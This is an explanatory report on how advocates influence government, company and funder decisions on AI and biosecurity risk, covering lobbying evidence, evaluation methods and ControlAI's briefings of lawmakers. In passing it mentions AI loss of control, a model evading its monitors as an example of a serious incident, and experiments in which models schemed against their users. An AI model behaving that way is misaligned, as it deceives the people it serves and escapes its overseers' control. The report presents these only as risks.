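# Influencing institutional decisions on AI and biological risks: methods and evidence of effect

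## What institutional influence tries to change

Institutional influence is a deliberate effort to change what a government body, company, laboratory or funder decides or does. It includes advocacy, or work to persuade decision-makers or the public to support a position. Lobbying is advocacy aimed at particular legislation or official decisions, and many countries regulate it. Charities, trade associations, scientists and company employees all try to influence institutions. Some do so because they worry about advanced artificial intelligence, or about engineered and accidentally released pathogens, and because a fairly small number of organisations make the choices that raise or lower these risks.

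The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which no one can direct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market, come from wide use of the technology, even when it works as intended. The report, an expert review that governments set up after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

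Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses that people can cause biological harm without any help from AI. AI becomes a biosecurity concern when it makes doing so faster. In *AIxBio*, the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University says governance should cover at least two harms: AI making it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and AI helping someone create new pathogens able to start a pandemic. CSET points out that a digital design can't infect anyone until someone builds it. This explains the interest in DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom genetic material, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

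### Why these risks turn on institutional decisions

A company that makes something dangerous pays for the precautions itself, while other people bear much of the harm if the precautions fail. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure. The gap between the total harm and the company's share of it is widest for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. For example, a hypothetical product with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage imposes an expected cost of $1 billion a year on the world. If its maker is worth $50 billion, the maker's expected loss is $50 million a year, and a strictly self-interested owner would spend at most that much each year to remove the danger.

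Conscience and reputation can make real owners more careful, but competition discourages care. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI firms, argues that the race for market dominance and start-ups' struggle to survive compound each other, pushing the care firms take over rare disasters further below the efficient level. DNA suppliers face similar pressure. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, says the White House acknowledges in its screening policy that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards.

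Feedback on rare risks also comes slowly. A hospital that neglects hand-washing sees the infections within weeks, but a laboratory that neglects a one-in-a-thousand risk will, in nearly every year, have the same record as one that controls it, so customers, investors and voters cannot tell the two apart. Governments then face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Developers also hold much of the existing evidence and often withhold it for commercial reasons.

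Public bodies will not necessarily choose well. Agencies have their own incentives, including keeping their power and budgets, and people also try to change those incentives.

### Two aims

People who try to influence institutions often seek a particular decision, such as making DNA synthesis screening mandatory. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Congress, a bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. Another goal is safety disclosure by AI developers. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

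Others want governments to have an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems. *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026) reported in July that two US congressmen had introduced a bill to create such a power. In September, members of the House of Lords called for a similar British power, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The British government refused, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

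The more general aim is to improve how an institution decides on any question. The main writers on this aim come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and they call it "improving institutional decision-making". Moss, Clayton and Green distinguish it from promoting specific ideas. The Effective Institutions Project, which grew out of the same circle, defines an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually with a legal identity, so a ministry counts but "the media" does not. It defines decision-making very broadly, to include everything from setting an organisation's basic purpose to the daily running of its programmes.

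The project describes two ways to make such decisions better for the world. An institution can adopt better goals, for instance by considering everyone its decisions affect instead of only its most powerful constituents, or it can get better at achieving the goals it has. The project judges the quality of decisions by how they are made, because outcomes also depend on luck. Its criteria are whether staff actually pursue the stated goals, whether important decisions get time and money in proportion to the stakes, whether decision-makers consider enough promising options, and whether their judgements and predictions are accurate.

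Practical proposals include expert staff, better use of evidence, and systematic forecasting. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011. The winning team, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that the combined predictions of its best forecasters were more accurate than those of the best individuals. According to the guide, however, forecasters have mostly proved themselves on well-defined questions about the near future, unlike questions about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and nobody knows much about how far good forecasts change decisions in large organisations.

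A more basic difficulty is that better methods help an institution pursue whatever goals it already has. The Effective Institutions Project acknowledges this and warns against helping an institution benefit itself in ways that harm the world. The field's boundaries are also not fully settled, and the project's organisers surveyed 74 people to learn which topics they thought belonged in it.

Efforts to change a particular decision are easier to judge, since anyone can see whether the law passed. Efforts to improve institutions more generally could help with dangers that no bill yet addresses, which matters because the best AI models improve from month to month while major laws take years. In practice the two aims overlap, because a screening law works only if the officials responsible for it can tell a good screening test from a bad one.

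### Who decides

| Decision-maker | What it can do | What it cannot do, or not easily |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Bind everyone in its territory, create agencies, vote money | Act quickly, or carry out its own laws |
| President, prime minister, ministers | Issue orders within existing law, direct agencies, attach conditions to public money | Create wide new duties without legislation, or bind their successors |
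| Agencies and regulators | Write detailed rules and standards, inspect, test, punish | Exceed the powers and budgets that others give them |
| International bodies | Gather evidence, set common standards, host negotiations | Compel states or companies, except where members have given them that power, as in the European Union |
| Company boards and executives | Delay a product, pay for testing, change policy within days | Bind competitors, or ignore owners for long |
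| Research funders | Refuse a project, or set conditions, before the work begins | Reach work that others pay for |

These limits determine how much a policy win can achieve. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The executive could do this without a new law because it was setting a condition on government funding. For the same reason, as NTI notes, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Center for Health Security (2025), discussing an earlier version of the rule, put the federally funded share of American life-science research at about 75 per cent and urged Congress to cover the rest. The policy probably protects against less misuse than that percentage suggests, because a person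 who plans misuse can choose to buy without federal money.

Congress could make rules for every supplier in the country, but getting a decision from it is harder. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes rare agreement on screening, with support from both parties and the industry, yet it still lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles.

Firms can also escape a country's rules by moving somewhere with looser ones. An international agreement would help, but it would require long negotiations and some loss of national freedom. A country with a large market can partly make up for the lack of an agreement. Hopkins suggests that American requirements may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain has tried a more direct approach. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reported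 in October that the government had proposed a clause allowing it to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. It would be hard to use this power against a company with no British staff or assets.

Research funders can act earlier than anyone else in the table, before a risky experiment begins. NTI (2025) found no agreed method for reviewing a project's biosecurity risks before funding it, and asked Congress to require such reviews for federally funded work. NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a funder of vaccine research, have launched the Bio Funders Compact, a voluntary pledge whose signatories test their own approaches and share what works.

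### The path of a decision

Suppose a small research group wants developers of frontier AI to report serious safety incidents to a national agency within three days. For the proposal to provide lasting protection, it has to get through seven stages: attention, belief, drafting, adoption, implementation, enforcement, and survival after a change of government.

At first, ministers are not thinking about incident reports. A focusing event, such as a sudden accident or an alarming demonstration, often draws their attention to a problem. Public campaigns and election promises can do so too, and exercises try to imitate a focusing event without the damage. Severance, who works on biosecurity policy at NTI, describes a fictional scenario about AI and biology that the organisation ran for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference. NTI uses simulated newscasts to make such scenarios feel real.

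An official who has noticed the problem may still doubt that it is serious, or that a reporting rule would help. Direct briefings, research findings and experts whom their ministry colleagues already trust work mainly by changing such beliefs. Severance recommends that industry, academics and security specialists bring policymakers the same message, so that officials need not fear siding with one group against another. This is a practitioner's judgement about what persuades people, but no measurement is given to support it.

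Someone then has to write the rule and decide which companies count as developers, whether an incident is "serious" when a model evades its monitors or only when a person gets hurt, and when the three days begin. Outside researchers and lawyers often supply draft text, and specialists on loan to a government department may write it themselves. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a Paris workshop wanted measurable "if–then" thresholds, which trigger a safeguard when an indicator crosses a set level. The incident rule would also benefit from a clear trigger. Even so, some good drafts become orphaned policies, which are worked-out proposals that nobody is presenting to the people who could adopt them.

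Adoption is the formal decision to accept a measure, such as passing a law, issuing an order or signing a commitment. Lobbying, campaign money and public pressure have the most influence at this stage, and both supporters and opponents use them. Developers might ask Parliament to limit reports to incidents that have already injured someone, while the finance ministry objects to the cost. Governments can still act after refusing a measure. About a month after the British government rejected a shutdown power, it proposed the inspection clause that Smith described.

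If the incident rule passes, the next stage is implementation, the work of turning an adopted measure into changed behaviour. The agency needs a secure way to receive reports, staff who understand them and money to pay those staff, so experts who take government posts can matter as much at this stage as during drafting. America's screening policy gives the comparable job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Because a law can pass without changing behaviour enough, some campaigners set targets for the behaviour itself. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to be screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous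 sequences in realistic tests.

If a developer files no incident reports for a year, the agency cannot tell whether the developer had no incidents or hid them. Enforcement therefore requires the right to inspect, inspectors who can understand what they find, and penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. The screening policy's penalties are fairly strong for those it covers. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole university.

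Finally, the government changes. New ministers can usually withdraw an order more easily than they can repeal a law, and they can cut the funding for either. In 2025, a new American president overrode his predecessor's version of the screening rules, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. Elections and public pressure matter again at this stage, as do officials who stay in their posts and companies that have paid to comply and want their rivals to do the same.

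The risk of failure compounds across the stages. If the incident rule had a 70 per cent chance of clearing each stage, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of clearing all seven. An awareness campaign that guaranteed attention would raise that to only about 12 per cent. These figures are invented, and real stages can overlap or happen in a different order. In a crisis, for example, a measure can go from first notice to adoption within weeks and be drafted afterwards.

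The process is shorter inside a company. The same research group could ask one developer to publish reports of its incidents voluntarily, and employees, investors or large customers could press the board to agree. The board could adopt the policy within a week. However, no outside inspector would check the reports, and the company could drop the practice just as quickly under a new chief executive or in response to a rival's faster release.

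## How success is measured and how often campaigns win

Suppose Parliament passes the three-day incident rule. The research group that drafted it claims credit to its donors. So do a trade union, two peers, a newspaper that ran a series on AI accidents, and a developer that already reported its own incidents and wanted its rivals to bear the same burden. All of them may have helped. A funder deciding whom to support next year needs to know each one's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that effort, but nobody can observe the latter.

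A campaign's effect is even harder to identify when many others are trying to influence the same decision. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, an unusually large study of lobbying in Washington, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) counted an average of 23 important participants on each issue. About 40 per cent of them were government officials arguing for one side. An outside group that thinks it persuaded an official may have found one who already agreed.

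Officials rarely say whether a campaign changed their decision. A minister would rather credit the evidence or the voters than a lobbyist, and may not know which of a dozen briefings made the difference. Advocacy groups have an incentive to claim credit, because they raise money on their victories, and they seldom publish accounts of campaigns that failed. Successful defensive campaigns leave even less evidence, because their only result is that a bill never appears.

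Advocates also put effort where success already looks likely. Baumgartner and colleagues note that lobbyists prefer issues with some chance of progress, and *Policy Influence*, a study of public campaigns aimed at American agencies, raises the possibility that coalitions mobilise the public when they already expect to win. A group that backs only bills that are about to pass will have a high success rate but no effect on the outcomes. Success rates can also understate influence. Firms spend most when they face a serious threat, so heavy spending may accompany defeats that would have been worse without it.

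### From meetings to reduced risk

Meetings, briefings and published reports are measures of a group's activity. Speeches and signatures are intermediate results, including the signature counts that the campaign group ControlAI publishes. The later results are adoption of a proposal and then a reduction in risk, which is the purpose of the work.

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. A legislator can sign a statement with little effort or political risk. Policy adoption can also be a misleading measure. One campaign that Baumgartner and colleagues followed wanted standard health insurance to cover hearing tests for newborns. In 1999, after many years, Congress funded 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each. The campaigners called this a first step, but a simple tally of wins would count it the same as a law that gave them everything they wanted.

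Evaluators cannot directly observe whether the risk of a rare catastrophe has fallen, so they have to use proxies, such as the share of DNA suppliers that catch a disguised order for a dangerous sequence. This share is still a much closer proxy for reduced risk than a count of meetings.

### Tracing a single case

An evaluator usually has one campaign to study and no comparison group. In *contribution analysis*, she starts with the campaign's own account of how its work was supposed to produce the result and writes it out as a series of steps. The steps might be that a briefing reached an adviser, the adviser put its wording into the draft, and the minister kept it. She then gathers evidence for each step, looks for other possible causes of the result, and investigates further where the evidence is weak. If the evidence supports every step and no other cause fully explains the result by itself,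 she concludes that the campaign contributed.

Textbooks divide the method into six steps. Evaluators at the consultancy Itad admit in *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide based on five evaluations of advocacy, that they have not managed to carry out all six fully, or in order. Nobody raised a hand when they asked an audience of evaluators whether anyone had done so.

*Process tracing* tests a causal claim by looking for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. *Qualitative Methods* distinguishes evidence that evaluators must find for the claim to survive (a "hoop test") from evidence that would strongly support the claim because little else could explain it (a "smoking gun"). Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* combines the two methods and grounds them in Bayesian probability. Under this approach, evaluators should adjust their confidence in a claim according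 to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Some invented numbers show the difference. An evaluator begins 30 per cent confident that a briefing changed a draft rule.

- **Hoop test:** did the briefing come before the draft? She puts the chance of finding that it did at 95 per cent if the briefing mattered (diaries contain mistakes) and 60 per cent if it did not. Finding that it came first raises her confidence only to 40 per cent. Finding that it came afterwards cuts it to 5 per cent.
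- **Smoking gun:** does the draft repeat an odd phrase from the briefing? The chance is 40 per cent if the briefing mattered and 2 per cent if it did not. Finding the phrase raises her confidence from 30 to 90 per cent. Failing to find it lowers it only to about 21 per cent.

Evaluators have used process tracing on real advocacy. Punton and Welle, in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, draw on an early attempt to assess Oxfam's contribution to advancing universal health care in Ghana. But Befani and Mayne state that their procedure increases confidence that an intervention had an impact and does not measure the impact itself. An evaluator can be 90 per cent sure that a briefing mattered without knowing whether it raised the chance of adoption by two percentage points or by fifty. Finding an odd phrase from the briefing in the final rule shows where the wording came from, but not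 whether the rule would have been adopted without the briefing, because another group might have supplied different wording for the same rule.

### A formula for expected effect

To compare campaigns, a funder needs sizes, even rough ones. A simple formula puts them together:

**expected effect = change in probability of adoption × probability of proper implementation × risk reduced × time the measure lasts**

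Only the *change* in probability counts, so a group gets little credit for a law that was going to pass anyway. "Risk reduced" means the reduction in expected harm for each year that the measure works. For example, a measure that cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic killing a million people by 0.1 percentage points prevents 1,000 deaths a year on average. "Time" should include only the years in which the measure would not otherwise have been in place. If another campaign would have won the same law three years later, "time" is three years, however long the law stays in force.

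All the figures in this table are invented.

| Campaign | Change in probability of adoption | Probability of proper implementation | Expected deaths prevented per year | Years | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening law with inspectors | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Same law without inspectors | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Voluntary pledge by suppliers | 0.30 | 0.80 | 20 | 2 | about 10 |

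The pledge campaign scores best on the two probabilities. It is six times as likely as either of the others to determine whether adoption happens, and suppliers will probably keep their promise. But it achieves only a twentieth as much as the first campaign, because the promise is small and short-lived.

Probabilities can't go above one, so there is a limit to how much a strong factor can make up for one near zero. Suppose the law without inspectors began with a 20 per cent chance of passing. A campaign that made it certain to pass would raise the first factor to 0.80 and the expected effect to 160 deaths prevented. That is fewer than the 200 prevented by adding five percentage points to the chances of a law with inspectors.

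The factors also affect each other. Campaigners often raise the chance of adoption by accepting a weaker measure, and a clumsy campaign can provoke opposition and make adoption less likely. Implementation can fail at several stages, and the chance of proper implementation depends on getting through all of them. With AI, a measure may stop working long before the law ends, since a threshold written for this year's models may miss the dangers of next year's.

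The outcomes of many earlier campaigns are a better starting point for estimating the first factor than campaigners' own hopes, which they tend to rely on.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to study typical lobbying issues, whereas journalists and scholars usually pick fights that were dramatic or reached a vote. They drew organisations at random from the disclosure reports that American lobbyists must file, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from permanent trade relations with China to what the Medicaid programme pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities.

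Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each a set of people who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. They followed each issue through two Congresses, or about four years.

| What happened to the policy | Issues after about two years | Issues after about four years |
|---|---|---|
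| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The share of the 98 issues that saw some change rose from 31 per cent after two years to 41 per cent after four, so about 60 per cent saw none. On 62 of the issues, lobbying had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it. The changes were usually large. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90 per cent, which forced refineries to install expensive new equipment.

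Drutman (2010), in *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, calls 40 per cent an astonishing success rate, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. However, the figure counts issues on which policy changed, rather than campaigns that succeeded. On 22 issues, rival sides sought different changes, so a change could disappoint some of those who had asked for one, and lobbyists who defend existing policy succeed when it stays the same. The researchers' statistical model is a better guide for would-be reformers. In that model, a typical side seeking change has about a 24 per cent chance of at least modest change within two years, provided the president's administration does not oppose it.

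Even the 24 per cent success rate overstates the campaigns' effect, because some of those changes would have happened without them. It is probably also too high for a proposal picked at random, because the sample left out ideas so hopeless that no lobbyist was spending time on them.

According to Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of lecture slides (Baumgartner, 2008), reports that the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50 per cent. The side with more allies at the top of government won 78 per cent of the time, though only 23 issues allowed that comparison.

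Money still matters to a campaign. In the model, moving a side that sought change from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources relative to its opponents raised its chance of success within two years from 17 to 32 per cent. For defenders of existing policy, the same move raised it from 76 to 94 per cent. Resources explain little overall because opposing sides usually have similar amounts. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues where reformers had the advantage, and stayed the same on 6 of the 7 where defenders had it.

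Coalitions also included both rich and poor organisations. In an unsuccessful campaign against a tax on phone bills, telephone companies paid all the costs and recruited consumer groups to associate the campaign with ordinary people. Since everyone on a side gets the same result, this mixing weakens any link between an organisation's wealth and its success.

The White House mattered more. When the administration pushed for a change, the defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. When it resisted a change, the reformers' chance of success fell from 24 to 6 per cent. These gaps probably overstate presidents' power, because presidents may prefer fights they expect to win. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that an American campaign on AI should consider the administration's position before the size of its own budget.

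The findings apply least well to regulators. The researchers interviewed lobbyists who dealt mainly with Congress, and they acknowledge that their method may undercount lawsuits and matters that only an agency handles. A review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that agency decisions may not attract such broad and evenly matched sides, which would make it easier for powerful groups to get their way. Agencies write the technical standards for DNA screening and may do the same for AI, so decisions on those standards may lack the balance that the researchers found in Congress.

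### Why blocking is easier

The status quo advantage means that blocking a change is easier than making one. A bill needs a sponsor, a committee willing to take it up, time for a vote and a majority in each chamber, so opponents can defeat it by denying it any one of these. Often they do not need to act at all, because legislators have far more proposals than they can consider.

*Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) uses the same 98 issues to compare sides seeking change with sides defending existing policy. More than a third of the sides seeking change complained of inattention or lack of support, compared with 17 per cent of defenders. They also worked harder. For example, about 48 per cent of them drafted legislative language, compared with 23 per cent of defenders. Defenders usually won, so judging these campaigns by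 their activity would have ranked the less successful side higher.

Defenders also have the easier argument to make. A reformer must show that current policy is bad and that the replacement will be better, while a defender can just raise doubts about the replacement. About 45 per cent of the defending sides used only negative arguments. Hojnacki and colleagues connect this with the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, so a new rule's possible harms count for more than benefits of the same size.

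Baumgartner and colleagues found that the people in charge of the agenda had often helped to create the existing policy and needed persuading that it had failed. Most policies also have a community of specialists around them, so when an advocate leaves out an awkward fact, someone equally expert soon supplies it. This makes it hard for one new report or clever argument to transform a debate.

The same resistance helps to explain why successful changes are large. Legislators have little time, so those who take up a subject must already believe that the policy is seriously wrong. Politicians also watch each other, and once enough of them expect a bill to pass, its opponents may stop fighting and bargain to get something from it. Policy changed on ten of the 98 issues between the second year and the fourth, and all ten went straight from no change to significant change.

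Later evidence from state legislatures is consistent with this. Researchers rarely know which side each organisation took on each bill, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require lobbying organisations to report it. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used these records and found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when organisations lobbied against them. Lobbying did not win over members of the committees that handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, and a bill that never reaches the agenda fails without a vote.

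Organisations may choose to oppose bills that are already likely to fail, so the pattern does not prove that lobbying caused their defeat. The pattern is also consistent with the Washington study, because Butler and Miller looked at the positions that organisations took, while the weak result in Washington concerned their wealth.

Research on lobbying as a whole is patchier than either study suggests. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review of work on the US Congress, describes a survey by Burstein and Linton of 230 estimated effects from 53 articles. Political organisations had a statistically significant effect about half the time and an important one in about a fifth of cases. The reviewer is 70 per cent confident that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it, but found that almost every published paper reported some effect. Studies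 that found none may have gone unpublished, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is.

Broad agreement can sometimes overcome the status quo advantage. A law to reduce needle injuries among hospital workers, one of the 98 issues, passed both chambers of Congress without an opposing vote. But a proposal with broad agreement may still not get time on the agenda, as supporters of a DNA screening law have found.

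For AI, the advantage of defending the status quo currently lies with developers who want few obligations, since most safety commitments are still voluntary. If a strict law passed, that advantage would shift to its supporters, although new rules are more vulnerable at first. American unions campaigned for years for rules against workplace strain, which the Clinton administration issued after the 2000 election and the next Congress revoked. The Washington figures also cannot capture the fact that frontier AI models go on improving if Congress does nothing, whereas nursing-home payments stay roughly as they were.

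### Has money already won?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still believe that wealthy interests control policy in Washington. They may have won their main victories long ago and now need only protect existing policy. They may also decide which issues come up for debate.

Baumgartner and colleagues agree with much of this and give student loans as an example. Under the system they describe, banks lent to students and charged fees, while the federal government guaranteed repayment. The banks benefited each time Congress left this system alone, but a study of policy change would record only that nothing had happened.

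Baumgartner sets the point out as simple algebra. Assume, for the sake of argument, that policy depends only on power and chance:

policy = power + chance

It follows that:

change in policy = change in power + chance

The balance of power hardly changes over a few years, which leaves only chance to determine who wins a policy fight in that time. Wealth would then fail to predict the winner, even if it had determined all existing policy.

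This is a good answer to anyone who reads the study as proof that money is harmless. But one would expect weak correlations both if money had settled everything decades ago and if it had never settled anything, so the study cannot show which is true. It does support a narrower conclusion that is more useful to a small campaign, which is that having less money than the other side is not in itself a good reason to expect defeat.

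There is more direct evidence about which issues reach the agenda. Almost none of the 98 issues concerned the needs of the poor, and none was about raising the minimum wage. The organisations that named the issues were richer than the others involved in them. Drutman similarly concludes from the study that organisations may need money to take part at all. An analysis of nearly 800 lobbyists working on 77 issues, published by LSE (2013), found that money did not in itself make an organisation more successful, but was associated with certain tactics and traits, some of which were associated with success.

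Money may still bring influence to the very largest lobbies, but the evidence is mixed. The political scientists Gilens and Page compared the positions of leading interest groups with the outcomes of more than 2,000 policy questions, and found that the groups' positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* argues that a small top tier, with lobbyists everywhere all the time, usually gets its way while everyone else's spending cancels out. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that having lobbies from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful on a side did not help it win. On 17 issues, lobbies from the list opposed each other.

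The sceptic's objection may matter most for frontier AI. Nearly all of the 98 issues concerned existing policies, which reflected old bargains. Governments are only now writing their first binding rules for the most capable models, and whoever has the most influence over those rules will help set a status quo that is hard to change later. The weak link between money and victory in Washington twenty-five years ago may therefore understate how much AI companies' money can influence policy today.

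## Briefing lawmakers and officials directly

Direct briefing means explaining a problem to a politician or official in person, usually while asking them to do something about it. A group that cannot outspend its opponents can still ask for a meeting. Few politicians have time to study AI, so a briefing may be the first serious explanation of its risks they hear.

ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. It believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its chief executive, Miotti (2026), argues that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent it until enough decision-makers understand the danger. ControlAI has published unusually detailed accounts of how it briefs British parliamentarians and how many of them agree to help.

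### From a cold email to a public stance

ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports first looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to people with no known interest worked better than expected. When they did not answer, García Martínez kept writing, reasoning that a busy politician deals with whatever is at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some were grateful for the reminders. Each meeting was also a chance to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

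The briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so the office rarely has anyone who can research the subject.

A stranger from a campaign group lacks the authority to assert that AI could kill everyone, so García Martínez starts the meeting with a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The parliamentarian reads the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. García Martínez then explains that developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and describes experiments in which models schemed against their users.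 Next, García Martínez compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety first. Polls and press cuttings help to persuade politicians that voters care.

ControlAI then asks lawmakers to sign its own statement. The statement repeats the experts' warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and includes a request that Britain deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But the wording is easier to accept than it looks, because signatories pass on other people's warning without having to judge how likely extinction is, and ask the government only to do what it has already promised.

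ControlAI wants the signature to be public so that other lawmakers can see it. A politician who privately worries about AI may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and a list of colleagues from several parties reduces that fear. Signatories can then question ministers, ask for a debate or propose a change to a bill. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what could be done about the problem, and García Martínez now raises these options earlier.

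### How many lawmakers sign

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. A year later the share of briefed lawmakers who had signed was 48.5 per cent, according to a 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who counted 125 signatories on 5 May. Of these, 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the parliamentary work.

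The conversion rate covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI aimed its outreach at all UK lawmakers, according to Miotti, and the 125 signatories are about 9 per cent of them. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore several emails, so a group planning a similar campaign should not expect half of a legislature to sign.

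The rate also leaves out people who signed without a meeting, and there seem to have been many. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if each had been with a different lawmaker, a 48.5 per cent conversion rate would produce only about 80 signatures, some 45 fewer than the campaign had collected. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails directly produced five to ten signatures. Other lawmakers may have signed because colleagues had. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, supporters began to make introductions and meetings became easier to get.

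García Martínez adds that the message is now spreading "faster and faster", but the published totals suggest that recruitment sped up and then slowed. The number of signatories rose from roughly 25 in mid-May 2025 to just over 100 around December, or about 11 a month, and then to 125 the following May, or about five a month. ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded lawmakers, or its staff may have turned from collecting names to working on debates and amendments.

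The Canadian campaign had one staff member for most of the work. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, a November retrospective, Ishual (2026) reports briefing more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, including over 100 of the country's roughly 335 MPs, for at least half an hour each. According to the AI Governance Tracker, ControlAI's Canadian statement calls on the country to negotiate an international regime prohibiting superintelligence. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support it, a modest increase from the more than 30 who had signed when it began in June. If all of these supporters had been briefed, about 30 per cent of briefed lawmakers would have become supporters, close to the early British figure, although the Canadian request is more demanding.

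ControlAI has also appeared before four Canadian parliamentary committees, and Miotti says that its work led to a series of hearings there. But earlier work by other groups had made this easier, including that of AI Governance and Safety Canada, which has worked in the country since 2022. Its history, *the remarkable story of aigs canada*, says that growing numbers of parliamentarians and officials have heard about superintelligence and expressed sincere concern, but acknowledges that the issue "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa".

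In the United States, ControlAI counts more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Most were with staff, since lgonza's figures for roughly the first nine months include only 18 members. In its American campaign, ControlAI calls for a global ban on superintelligence but does not support moratoriums on data centres, because it thinks they would not reduce the extinction risk. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own ban (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The number of briefings does not show whether ControlAI contributed to that proposal.

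### Comparing ControlAI with other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They concluded that its recruitment was among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found in recent British political history.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism, and their figures are detailed enough to check.

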